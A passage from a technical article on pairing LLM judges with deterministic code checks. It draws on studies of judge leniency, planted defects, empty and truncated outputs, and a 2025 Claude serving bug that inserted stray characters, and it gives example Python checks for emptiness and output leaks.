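| Judge and task | Sound work accepted (q₁) | Faulty work rejected (q₀) | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most judges of program feedback, Jain and colleagues | over 96% | under 25% | about 94% or more |
| Qwen3-VL-30B on agent records, Sun and colleagues | 99.8% | 46.3% | 95% |
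| Claude Haiku 4.5 on checklist points, Zhu | 99.9% | 89.6% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on agent records, Sun and colleagues | 91.1% | 88.9% | 83% |
| Legal answers, *Beyond Case Law* | 85.0% | 96.8% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on agent records, Sun and colleagues | 80.9% | 87.2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on short programs, Jin and Chen | 41.5% | 93.4% | 38% |

A model's leniency seems to vary with the task and the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never rejected a point that was present in a science answer, but it marked 19% of successful agent runs as failures. GPT-4o gave failing legal scripts high marks, yet with a plain prompt it rejected 36% of the correct programs in Jin and Chen's larger set. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 88%. A developer therefore can't reuse values of q₁ and q₀ measured on another task or with an earlier version of the judge's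 prompt.

A structural gate adds less when the judge catches more faults by itself. With Claude Opus 4.8's rates in the 1,000-output example, the judge alone would catch about 89 of the 100 faults, and the gate would catch only 4 or 5 more. The judge would also reject 80 of the 900 sound outputs, and putting a gate in front of it would not prevent any of those rejections. On a harder subset of Sun and colleagues' records, drawn mostly from cases where human annotators had disagreed, the same model caught only 69.7% of failures. At that rate, the gate would catch 12 more of the 100 faults.

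## Defects planted in argument graphs, manuscripts and merged code

The estimate of how much a structural gate adds to a judge assumed that the judge misses structural faults as often as content faults. Three studies from 2026 can be used to test that assumption because each used both code and a language model to check material with structural faults. The model caught about 98% of the faults in argument graphs, 41% of those in clinical manuscripts and one of five in merged Java code. Most of this variation seems to come from differences in what the model was shown and what it was prompted to do.

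### Argument graphs

An argument graph records which statements in a text support or attack which others. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, took 112 short texts whose arguments people had already mapped, and converted them into graphs with 576 statements and 385 arguments. A very small invented graph might look like this:

```
s1: "The city should close Main Street to cars."
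s2: "Traffic there makes residents ill."
a1: s2 supports s1
```

The format also gives each statement a type and a proof standard, which sets how strong a case the statement needs. Each argument has a scheme, the pattern of reasoning it uses, such as an appeal to expert opinion.

The validator, a set of structural checks in code, works in three steps. The schema check confirms that every required field is present and that labels restricted to a fixed list use a value from it. The graph traversal then looks for duplicate identifiers, links to statements that don't exist, statements with no links, and cycles. To find a cycle, a program can follow the support links from one statement and record its path. If it reaches a statement already on the path, that statement supports itself. Adding "s1 supports s2" to the example would create a cycle. Finally, text matching confirms that the wording of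 each statement appears in the source, which catches statements that a model has made up.

Bąba and Chudziak made 404 faulty graphs by planting one defect in each. A reviewer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, checked each faulty graph and each of the 112 originals three times.

| Planted defect | Faulty graphs | Flagged in at least one run | Flagged in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field removed | 111 | 96% | 93% |
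| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a missing statement | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Cycle of support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The reviewer missed only about six of the 404 in all three runs, and the validator missed none.

The reviewer did worse on sound graphs, rejecting 11 of the 112, a false-reject rate of 9.8%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 6% to 17%. At the measured rates, if one graph in ten were faulty, nearly half of the reviewer's rejections would be mistakes.

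Some objections came from misreading exceptions. An exception is a premise that blocks an argument if it holds, such as "unless the bypass is still closed". The prompt explained this, but the reviewer sometimes treated an exception as support and reported that the argument defeated itself. The reviewer objected to 13.8% of the graphs with exceptions and 5.6% of those without, but with only 11 objections in total, the difference could be due to chance.

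The count of 11 excludes 218 of the reviewer's 261 objections, all of them about schemes. The original annotations had no schemes or proof standards, so Bąba and Chudziak filled these in mechanically. They excluded the objections about schemes because most were correct. Those correct objections count in the reviewer's favour, since the validator cannot detect when a permitted scheme is wrong for the text.

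False rejects do more harm when a rejection triggers a rewrite. In the earlier system that Bąba and Chudziak (2026) describe in *CAF-Gen*, a reviewer sends a rejected graph back to the model that wrote it, for up to five rounds. Each false reject adds another generation and another review, and the model may change something that was right.

### Speed and consistency

The reviewer took a median of 2,758 milliseconds per graph and the validator about 1 millisecond. Checking 1,000 graphs one after another would take 46 minutes with the reviewer and about a second with the validator. Parallel calls would shorten the wait but would not lower the cost.

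The reviewer also gave mixed verdicts on seven of the sound graphs (6.2%) across three identical calls. Bąba and Chudziak don't say whether one objection in three runs was enough to count a graph among the 11 false rejects. If it was, the seven graphs with mixed verdicts were probably among the 11, and requiring an objection in all three runs would have cut the false rejects to four. The reviewer would still have caught about 394 of the 404 defects, but each graph would have needed three calls instead of one.

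These calls ran at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and lowering it to zero makes verdicts more repeatable, but not fully so. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from rounding differences and the way the provider batches requests, which a developer can't control.

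*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero and gave more than one verdict on 20% of the pairs. That is well above the 6.2% found with three runs, though ten runs offer more chances for verdicts to differ. The overall winner was the same in every run, so unstable verdicts do less harm when a developer averages over many outputs than when a gate passes or rejects a single output.

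### A field with no list of permitted values

Bąba and Chudziak also had the same Gemini model label the 112 graphs itself. The schema listed the permitted values for statement types, proof standards and whether an argument supports or attacks its conclusion, and the model always used those values. But the schema accepted any text for an argument's scheme, and the model had only an informal instruction to use Walton's taxonomy, a standard catalogue of argument patterns.

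In 24 of the 112 graphs, a total of 27 arguments had schemes that were not in the catalogue. One had the scheme `undercutter_argument`, which names a way of attacking an argument rather than a pattern of reasoning.

The validator passed all of them because any text satisfied the schema. Bąba and Chudziak argue that the reviewer couldn't have caught them either, because it had no criterion to apply. But they don't report testing the reviewer on these graphs. It had raised 218 objections to schemes in the other graphs, so it might well have caught some.

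The remedy is to replace the first of these two declarations with the second, extended to the full catalogue:

```
"scheme": {"type": "string"}
"scheme": {"enum": ["expert_opinion", "negative_consequences"]}
```

With the full list, the validator would reject all 27 arguments. It would also reject 32 others in which the model gave a real scheme a non-standard name, so the code should first convert common variants to the standard names. If the developer also uses the list for constrained decoding, a model that can't write `undercutter_argument` may choose a permitted scheme that doesn't fit the text, an error that is harder to notice.

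### Clinical manuscripts

Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, tested MedSci Skills, a toolkit that writes medical papers with a language model and inspects them with 21 code checks. One check tests whether patient numbers add up, so a study that starts with 1,000 patients and excludes 160 must analyse 840. Another looks for claims about patients' future health in a study that observed each patient only once. Others read the files behind the paper, such as the analysis script and the bibliography.

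Nam and colleagues planted 27 defects, one at a time, mostly in three manuscripts that the toolkit had generated from public datasets. The check written for each defect caught it in all 27 cases. When they asked a model from the family that had generated the manuscripts to list every problem it could find, it found 11 of the 27.

| Planted defect | Number | Found by the model | Visible in the text it read? |
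|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a style convention | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| Fault in the analysis script | 5 | 1 | No |
| Bad entry in the bibliography file | 2 | 0 | No |
| Undefined citation key | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Inconsistent patient numbers | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Reporting guideline named incompletely | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Conclusion that the study design can't support | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Promised analysis missing | 1 | 1 | Yes |

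Seven of the defects were in files the model did not receive. It still got credit for one of them, a missing random seed in the script, perhaps because a reviewer can ask about the seed after reading only the methods section.

Without those seven, the model found 10 of 20. Nine of the 20 were breaches of style conventions, such as too many dashes or a sentence about AI use in the wrong place. As with the argument schemes, the prompt didn't mention these conventions, and few reviewers would think of the breaches as errors. The model found 9 of the remaining 11 defects, or 82%, which suggests a much more capable model than 41% does. But 11 defects are too few for a reliable rate, and the result comes from one prompt and one answer per defect.

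The checks' record of no false positives is also limited, because Nam and colleagues counted only false alarms about the planted type of defect, on manuscripts that the first author had already judged clean. While the toolkit was generating one of these manuscripts, a check wrongly reported an incomplete adjustment for confounders because it required a table grouped by exposure and the manuscript's table was grouped by outcome. Two more checks gave false alarms on the researchers' own paper, one of them because the paper discusses unsupported claims as examples. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since Nam founded the project that releases the toolkit, but anyone can rerun the code checks from the public archive.

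The checks found some real faults before anyone planted any. They flagged a file path in one analysis script because it would have worked only on the original machine, and a conclusion about prognosis in one study because the study had observed people only once.

### Merged Java code

A merge conflict arises when two programmers change the same lines and the version-control software can't tell which version to keep. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolve conflicts from open-source projects. Code inserted each resolution into its file and checked that no conflict markers remained, that the file parsed and that it declared nothing twice. If a check failed, the model received the error and could retry up to four times. The faults left after these retries were the models' own errors rather than planted ones.

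Five of the 132 graded resolutions failed the structural check. Three didn't parse and two contained duplicate declarations. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted four of the five. Shen concludes that structural correctness should not be left to a language model, but with only five failures, the judge's true acceptance rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

The judge wasn't lenient in general. On 292 human-labelled resolutions, it rejected all 111 bad ones and 64 of the 181 good ones. In the notation used for the judges of student feedback, q₀ was 100% and q₁ about 65%. A developer who assumed the same q₀ for structural faults would have expected the judge to reject all five.

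The judge's input probably explains much of this. The judge received only the conflicting lines, the model's resolution and the developer's resolution, and it had to decide whether the two resolutions matched in meaning. Without the rest of the file, it couldn't detect that the model's resolution repeated a method defined further down. Some parse failures, such as an extra closing brace, may also be visible only in the complete file.

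The structural check may have been wrong too. *javalang*, the library that parsed the files, targets Java 8, so it could reject valid code that uses newer Java features. Shen doesn't say whether this caused any of the three parse failures. If it did, the judge may have been right to accept that code. The check also tests only syntax, so it would pass a resolution that used an undefined variable.

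For conflicts that required a real choice between the two versions, the judge accepted 56 of 96 resolutions, or 58%. Three or four of those 56 had failed the structural check, and counting them as failures lowers the reported success rate to 54% or 55%.

### Why detection was 98% in one study and 41% in another

The reviewer of argument graphs received each graph in full, including the fields and links that contained the planted defects. Its role description, taken from the earlier system, included checking that identifiers were unique and that every required feature was present. The reviewer of manuscripts saw only part of the evidence and was asked only in general terms to find problems.

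Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how much such differences matter. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and compared several models with short and long prompts. These are the shares of all planted errors that each model found:

| Model | Astrophysics, one-sentence prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, one-sentence prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
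|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the same short prompt, detection rates differed by about 50 percentage points depending on the model. The detailed prompt, at 978 lines, helped the weaker models most. However, in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), instructions to verify the manuscript raised two weaker models' detection rate from 12.1% to only 22.2%.

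Access to the evidence made the clearest difference for errors about cited papers. In astrophysics, a system that always retrieved and read the cited paper found 46.7% of these errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, always retrieving the paper gave no advantage, probably because the models' training had already covered the literature. Developers can't assume that a judge will open a file just because it has permission to. In astrophysics, the coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. If a verdict depends on a file, the harness should put the file's contents in the prompt or check the file with code.

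The small size of its graphs, only three to ten nodes, may also have helped the graph reviewer. Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, asked recent models whether a chain of citations connected two papers. With chains of 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Finding a cycle requires a similar search for a chain that leads back to its starting point. The citations in that test were scattered through long texts, so a bare graph of the same size should be easier. But Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also found that accuracy fell steeply as graphs grew. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B, was correct 31.7% of the time on graphs of 10 nodes and 0.5% of the time on graphs of 10,000. Code that traverses a graph takes longer on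 a larger one, but its answer is just as reliable.

Size explains much less about the misses in the manuscripts, which averaged only about 1,600 words. Most of those misses concerned style conventions or files outside the text.

### Do planted defects favour the code?

Researchers who plant a defect know that the output is faulty without anyone having to label it. They have also used this method on the actions of clinical agents. The drawback is that they choose which defects to plant. Bąba and Chudziak planted only kinds of defects that their validator checks for, and they say that its perfect score holds by construction. Its lack of false rejects also holds by construction, since the validator had accepted all 112 original graphs before the test began. Nam and colleagues paired each defect with the check meant to catch it. In Shen's study, the check defined what counted as a structural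 failure.

A score of 100% in such a test shows that the code works as intended on those inputs, but it is weak evidence of what share of naturally occurring faults the code would catch. The results for speed and consistency don't have this problem, because they don't depend on which defects the researchers chose.

The model's score also depends on the choice of defects, because researchers can make them easier or harder to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) discarded a first set of errors planted in psychology papers because models found them too easily. The second set had 100 errors, including deletions as well as altered text, and the systems found between 30 and 71 of them. All seven errors that no system found were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Litvak says it is unknown how well these results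 apply to errors in real papers.

Deletions seem to be hard for models in general, and removed fields were the defect that the graph reviewer missed most often. Code can detect deletions easily if someone has listed what must be present. A schema check would detect a missing field in a graph of any size, but it wouldn't detect a missing disclosure statement unless the checklist required one.

The graphs that Gemini labelled itself are a better guide to the faults that models produce unprompted. The only faults Bąba and Chudziak report in them are invalid schemes, which appeared in 24 graphs, and the validator caught none of these. This was an unfavourable test for the validator, because the model had been given the correct structure and so had little opportunity to create a cycle or a broken link. Structural faults seem to be common in practice. When Bąba and Chudziak ran their earlier system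 on 402 essays, about 47% of the reviewer's flags concerned graph structure or missing and incorrect fields. Some of those flags were presumably mistaken, but code could probably do much of that reviewer's work.

Bąba and Chudziak recommend running the validator on every graph and asking the reviewer only about what exact tools can't decide, such as whether the graph matches the text. This could prevent some false rejects, which running the validator before an unchanged reviewer would not do. If the validator has confirmed that all identifiers are unique, the harness can ignore a reviewer's claim that two of them match. The harness would still have to handle misread exceptions, which the validator doesn't check. Bąba and Chudziak have not tested the full arrangement, so nobody knows how many of the 11 false rejects it would have prevented.

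## Empty proofs that a judge marked as complete

The models that reviewed manuscripts and merged code mostly missed faults that they couldn't see or weren't told to look for. In a project on mathematical proofs, a judge saw the whole answer, which contained no mathematics, and still gave it full marks.

### How the empty write-ups arose

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, trained five versions of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that differed only in their training data. Each version attempted 45 olympiad proof problems 32 times each, which gave 7,199 attempts to grade. Each attempt consisted of a long stretch of reasoning and a final write-up, and the judges graded only the write-up.

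In about a third of the attempts, the model never ended its reasoning properly, often because it had started repeating itself. The researchers ended these attempts themselves, because leaving them out would have favoured whichever version finished most often. They cut the reasoning where the repetition began or, if there was no repetition, after the last complete paragraph. They then added a fixed closing text and let the model write up to 5,000 more tokens.

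In some of these attempts, the model wrote no solution and just copied the problem repeatedly, with a marker for a new user message between the copies. Nearly all of these came from one version of the model, whose training data contained only the solutions that a larger model had found without help.

Three models graded every write-up from 0 to 7: Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received the write-up and a rubric, a marking scheme based on human solutions to the same problem. The procedure closely matches one by Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, where 0 means no progress and 7 a perfect proof. Nemotron graded each write-up five times, and the final score was the mean of the three judges, with Nemotron's five grades averaged first. These are the three examples that Mahdavi and colleagues give:

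| Length of the empty write-up | Nemotron (mean of five) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97,727 characters | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 145,397 characters | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 102,788 characters | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3.7 |

Nemotron's explanation for one of these grades mentioned "a complete, rigorous synthetic geometry proof". The phrase may describe the rubric, which contains a complete proof, but nobody tested this.

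An empty write-up that scored 2.3 beat most real ones, because these problems were hard for such a small model. The average attempt scored about 1, and roughly two-thirds scored less than that.

### Why five draws did not help

Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce an error that every draw shares. If a judge's grades for a write-up are off by b on average and vary around that average with variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean of n independent draws is

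b² + σ²/n

Nemotron's grades for ordinary proofs vary a lot, so averaging helps. On 90 proofs that people had also graded, a single draw correlated with the human grades at 0.563, and the mean of five draws correlated at 0.726. On the empty write-ups in the table, b was 7 and all five draws agreed, so further draws would presumably also have given 7.

Adding other judges helped more because the Gemini models mostly didn't share the error. But averaging three judges still leaves a third of one judge's error in the score. The median would have given the three examples scores of 0, 0 and 4.

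### A rule based on disagreement

Mahdavi and colleagues added a rule for cases where Nemotron gives the highest of the three scores and that score is at least four points above the lowest. The write-up then gets Gemini 3.1's score alone, which is 0 for all three examples.

The rule applied to 53 of the 7,199 attempts. It changed no version's mean score by more than 0.04, although the version with most of the empty write-ups led the baseline by only 0.07. The rule matters more for the best score across several attempts, because a single empty write-up raises that score to 2.3 on a problem where the version otherwise scores 0.

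The rule doesn't test whether a write-up is empty, so it can also lower the score of a real proof. If Nemotron gives a real proof 7, Gemini 2.5 gives it 6 and Gemini 3.1 gives it 0, the rule lowers its score from 4.3 to 0. Only 25 of the 53 attempts came from the version that produced nearly all the empty write-ups, so most of the other 28 were probably real attempts on which the judges disagreed.

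The rule lowered the correlation between the combined score and the human grades from 0.802 to 0.770, barely above the 0.766 for Gemini 3.1 alone. It applied to two of the 90 human-graded proofs, although none of the 90 was empty. The researchers accepted the drop because these proofs contained no example of the failure they wanted to fix.

With a threshold of five points, the rule would have left all 90 proofs alone but missed 16 empty write-ups. None of those 16 can have received scores of 7, 0 and 0, so the judges' errors on empty write-ups evidently varied more than the three examples suggest.

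### What an emptiness check would have done

A structural check could have stopped the empty write-ups before any judge graded them. The simplest version strips the whitespace and tests whether anything remains, but it would have passed all three examples, which run to about 100,000 characters or more. The code first has to delete text that doesn't count as an answer:

```
def clean(s):                      # remove markup and extra blanks
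    return " ".join(re.sub(r"[#*`$]", " ", s).split())

def is_empty(output, prompt, boilerplate, min_words):
    text, prompt = clean(output), clean(prompt)
    for piece in [prompt] + [clean(b) for b in boilerplate]:
        text = text.replace(piece, " ")
    rest = clean(text)
    return len(rest.split()) < min_words or rest in prompt
```

Here `boilerplate` is a list of fixed strings, such as the closing text the harness adds, the markers between messages, and headings like "Solution:".

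Suppose the problem is "Prove that the sum of two even numbers is even." The output is two copies of that sentence and the start of a third, "Prove that the sum of", which the token limit cut off. The code deletes the complete copies. The five remaining words also occur in the prompt, so the function returns `True` and the write-up scores 0.

Suppose the output restates the problem once and continues: "Let the numbers be 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is even." After the code deletes the restatement, 16 words remain, and the proof goes on to the judges. The minimum word count has to stay low, because a minimum of 20 would reject this correct proof.

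Unlike the rule on disagreement, this check would not affect real proofs that the judges disagree about. It would probably have kept the correlation on the 90 human-graded proofs at 0.802, and it would have saved seven judge calls for each empty write-up. But nobody has run it on these write-ups, and it has obvious gaps. If the model changed one word each time it copied the problem, the code would miss the copies. It would also pass "I will now prove the theorem" if the minimum were six words or fewer, so the judges would still have to catch write-ups that promise a proof but don't give one.

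Some benchmarks already use a gate like this. *SleuthBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find hidden patterns in tables, marks an empty answer as incorrect without calling its judge.

An empty answer can also come from the test setup rather than the model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the model Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 multiple-choice questions because of the prompt template. It scored 1.0%, while the median for comparable models was 91.9%. On the same benchmark, 473 of Gemma 4's 500 outputs contained text but no usable answer. In the audit's example, Gemma copied the placeholder "ANSWER: X" from the instructions until it ran out of tokens.

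A whitespace test would pass Gemma's output, but the function above would catch it if the boilerplate list included the placeholder. The harness should also count empty answers separately from wrong ones. A count of 490 empty answers will lead a developer to check the template, when a score of 1.0% alone might have led them to blame the model.

### Judges on blank input

The empty proofs contained some text, but *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on blank input. The judge compared two identical answers and could choose a winner or declare a tie. The correct verdict was always a tie. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical real text, but chose a winner on all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs that contained only whitespace.

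Pooling these results would give an error rate of 80 in 120, or 67%, which is not the rate for either kind of input. A developer could wrongly conclude from the pooled rate that the judge is unreliable on ordinary answers, or could miss the problem by testing only ordinary answers.

The 80 wrong verdicts are closer to two pieces of evidence than to 80, because the judge received the same prompt 40 times at temperature zero for each of the two kinds of blank input. The paper's tests of newer judges used only real text, so they don't show whether those judges handle blank input better.

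Usami and colleagues note that this behaviour may not matter in a system that rejects empty answers before judging. When both answers in a comparison should contain text, code can decide any case with a blank answer. A non-empty answer beats an empty one, and if both are empty, both fail.

### Truncated answers

Truncation is easier to detect than emptiness if the harness records why the model stopped writing. It's less clear what to do about it.

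In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to give feedback to dental hygiene students. They limited each answer to 1,536 tokens, three times the typical length of a training answer. One model, Qwen3-8B, reached the limit in 35 of 400 answers across two training sizes. In nearly all of these, it gave its feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text.

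Five judges scored these answers from 0 to 1 on several criteria. The table compares the average scores of the 35 truncated answers with those of the other 365:

| Judge | Completeness: truncated | Completeness: others | Relevance: truncated | Relevance: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.829 | 0.846 | 0.436 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.892 | 0.939 | 0.629 | 0.998 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.807 | 0.781 | 0.479 | 0.988 |
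| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.914 | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.992 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.607 | 0.990 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's slightly higher completeness score for truncated answers may not be the failure that DeShong and colleagues consider it. The criterion was whether the answer covered the important clinical points, and an answer can cover them before it runs on. With only 35 answers, a difference of 0.026 could also be due to chance. Granite's relevance score of 0.979 is harder to defend, because much of the text was unrelated to the student's question.

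Truncated answers can also distort a comparison between models. Five judges and seven criteria gave 35 comparisons between the two models at the largest training size. The other model, Granite-4.1-8B, led in 29 of them, but in only 26 when the researchers excluded truncated answers. At the middle training size, its lead on relevance and on following instructions met their standard of evidence only when they included truncated answers. A developer might close such a gap by making the trailing model stop on time, without improving its advice.

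Rejecting every attempt that reaches a limit would be a mistake, because it would discard many good proofs. In the proof project, 160 write-ups scored 6 or 7 out of 7, and 55 of them, about a third, came from attempts that the researchers had forced to a close before the reasoning was finished. In some of these attempts, the model had probably found the proof before it began to repeat itself.

The check should apply to the part of the output that the reader or the next program receives. If that part is JSON without its closing brace, code can reject it. If it is sound dental advice followed by unrelated text, trimming may be enough, but someone has to decide where the advice ends.

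### Blank verdicts from the judge

Judges can also return empty replies. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge machine-written code comments in five human languages. The judges had to return a list of errors and an overall label as JSON, but some replies were valid JSON with empty fields. These were rare overall, but when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B left the fields empty in more than 60% of its replies for Polish and more than 80% for Dutch.

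A parse check passes these replies. An empty error list is also the correct verdict on a faultless comment, so a harness that reads only the list would treat a blank reply as approval. The schema should require a label from a fixed set, such as "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect", so that a blank label fails. The harness then has to record the verdict as missing, because a default score would hide the problem again.

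Repeating a failed call may not help. In the dental study, Gemma-4-31B failed to return 137 of 8,400 scores, and rerunning those items at temperature zero left the same scores missing. Dropping the missing scores isn't entirely safe either, since they were more common with longer prompts. Changing the prompt or using another judge seems a better fallback.

Usami and colleagues decided in advance not to report a judge's results if more than 1% of its replies were unusable. One judge stayed within this limit, with a single empty, cut-off reply in 960 calls. Another wrapped 211 of 612 replies in code-block marks, which broke the required format, so they excluded it.

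### When a short or empty answer is correct

An empty answer to a proof problem is always wrong, so the emptiness check can reject it without further grading. On some other tasks, an empty answer can be correct.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a judge gave 10 out of 10 to the answer "3." for the cube root of 27. A two-word minimum would have rejected this correct answer. The function above accepts it if the minimum is one word, but would wrongly reject "yes" if the prompt said "Answer yes or no", because that word also appears in the prompt. For such questions, the developer should remove the test that looks for the remaining text in the prompt.

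Setting the minimum length from existing labels can make this worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a case in which the reference label scored a correct "no" at 2 and a long jumble of unrelated text at 4. A developer who tuned a length check to agree with such labels would make it reject correct answers.

A refusal can also look like an empty answer if the service puts it in a separate field, so the harness should read that field first. Code can then record the refusal, but whether the model should have refused depends on the request, so that verdict has to come from a judge or a label on the task.

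The same problem occurs with agents' actions. If a user asks an agent to delete duplicate records and there are none, the agent should delete nothing. A check that fails every trajectory without a deletion would penalise the correct behaviour and favour agents that delete something anyway. The developer can mark such tasks in advance and compare the records before and after the run. Requiring the agent to report that it found no duplicates also helps, because otherwise an agent that checked and did nothing would look the same as one that crashed at the start.

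## Stray characters in Claude's answers in August and September 2025

In late August 2025, some answers from Anthropic's Claude models had a few Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of otherwise normal English text. Anthropic's evaluations missed this flaw at first, although a few lines of code can detect such characters.

### The fault and its timeline

A trained model runs on serving software, which computes a probability for each candidate token and picks the next one. A fault in this software can corrupt the output even though the model hasn't changed. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers behind the Claude API, which developers' programs use to call the models. These servers used TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the misconfiguration caused an error during token generation.

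| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August | The fault begins to affect Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| 28 August | It ends for the two Opus models |
| 2 September | It ends for Sonnet 4 |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports two bugs, neither with these dates |
| 12 September | Anthropic says it has found the root causes of the quality problems |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes a postmortem covering three bugs |

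The September notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) mention only degraded quality, not stray characters. Two other bugs overlapped with the one that caused the stray characters. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. The other was a compiler bug that affected Haiku 3.5. Anthropic said the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause.

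### Why evaluations missed it

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic identified the problems only after many complaints from users. That autumn, users also complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI's product metrics showed no immediate sign of trouble. One complaint was that answers changed language mid-sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes this to a bug in constrained sampling, which is closely related to the constrained decoding that prevents broken JSON. The bug pushed the model into token sequences unlike those it had learned from, and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

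Faults this rare are hard to find with an ordinary evaluation. If a fault corrupts a share r of outputs, the probability that a test of n outputs includes at least one corrupted output is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.25%, a test of 100 outputs has a 22% chance of including an affected output, and a 95% chance takes about 1,200 outputs. Even then, the average score would fall by at most about a quarter of a point out of 100, too little to notice. A count of English answers containing Thai or Korean is much more sensitive, because it should normally be close to zero.

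Some faults also don't appear under ordinary test conditions. In 2026, users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in long coding tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, an unsigned summary of the company's account, says that engineers couldn't reproduce the fault in a standard environment. When they simulated the live system under heavy load, it appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. The main cause was that the software could reuse the memory holding one request's intermediate results before it had finished writing to that memory. An evaluation on a lightly loaded server might never have triggered the fault.

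In response, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters and promised continuous monitoring and more sensitive evaluations, run in more places. InfoQ quotes a software developer, Mike Hearn, who criticised the plan for relying on more evaluations when the company seemed to lack unit tests. These are small pieces of code that compare a result with a known correct one. Hearn's example was the compiler bug, but his criticism applies at least as well to stray characters, since a fixed rule can detect them.

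### Why a judge may pass such an answer

In Tibo's example, Codex explains in English where a program calls a certain function and concludes that only demonstration code depends on it. The last sentence is in Korean and says that anyone who removes the function should change the demonstration code to issue a different command directly. The advice is relevant, so a judge that reads Korean could reasonably call the answer correct, but a programmer who doesn't read Korean misses the one sentence that says what to do.

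*OLA* (2026), a study of how models choose their output language, found similar insertions. When users mixed Korean and English, some replies included Chinese or Cyrillic text that still fitted the meaning, so a judge that grades meaning is unlikely to penalize it.

Even a judge that notices the characters may take off only a point, so an answer otherwise worth 9 out of 10 would still pass if the pass mark is 7. In the study of feedback for dental students, one judge gave almost full marks for relevance to answers that ended in unrelated text, so a judge could easily take nothing off for a few stray characters. Asking the judge a separate question about stray characters would probably help, but code can check for them too.

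### Building a leak filter

A leak filter can combine three tests.

The first test looks for the model's control tokens and template markers, such as those that open a user's turn or end a message. Developers can usually get a list of these from the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. It would have caught the empty proofs in which a marker for a new user message separated the copies of the problem.

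The second test identifies each letter's script and compares it with the scripts expected in the answer. *TLPO* (2026), a paper on training models to stay in one language, does this with Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number and a name. The name usually begins with the script, as in "THAI CHARACTER KO KAI".

The third test looks for tool calls or citation markers that the application should have removed or turned into links. The pattern depends on the application. Here the invented markers look like `{cite:2}`:

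```
import re, unicodedata
MARKERS = re.compile(r"\{(cite|tool):[^}]*\}")

def script(ch):
    return unicodedata.name(ch, "UNKNOWN").split()[0]

def leaks(output, control, expected):
    found = [t for t in control if t in output]
    found += [m.group() for m in MARKERS.finditer(output)]
    found += [c for c in output
              if c.isalpha() and script(c) not in expected]
    return found
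```

Suppose a user asks in English how to boil an egg, and the model replies:

```
Boil the egg for ten 分钟, then cool it in cold water {cite:2}.
```

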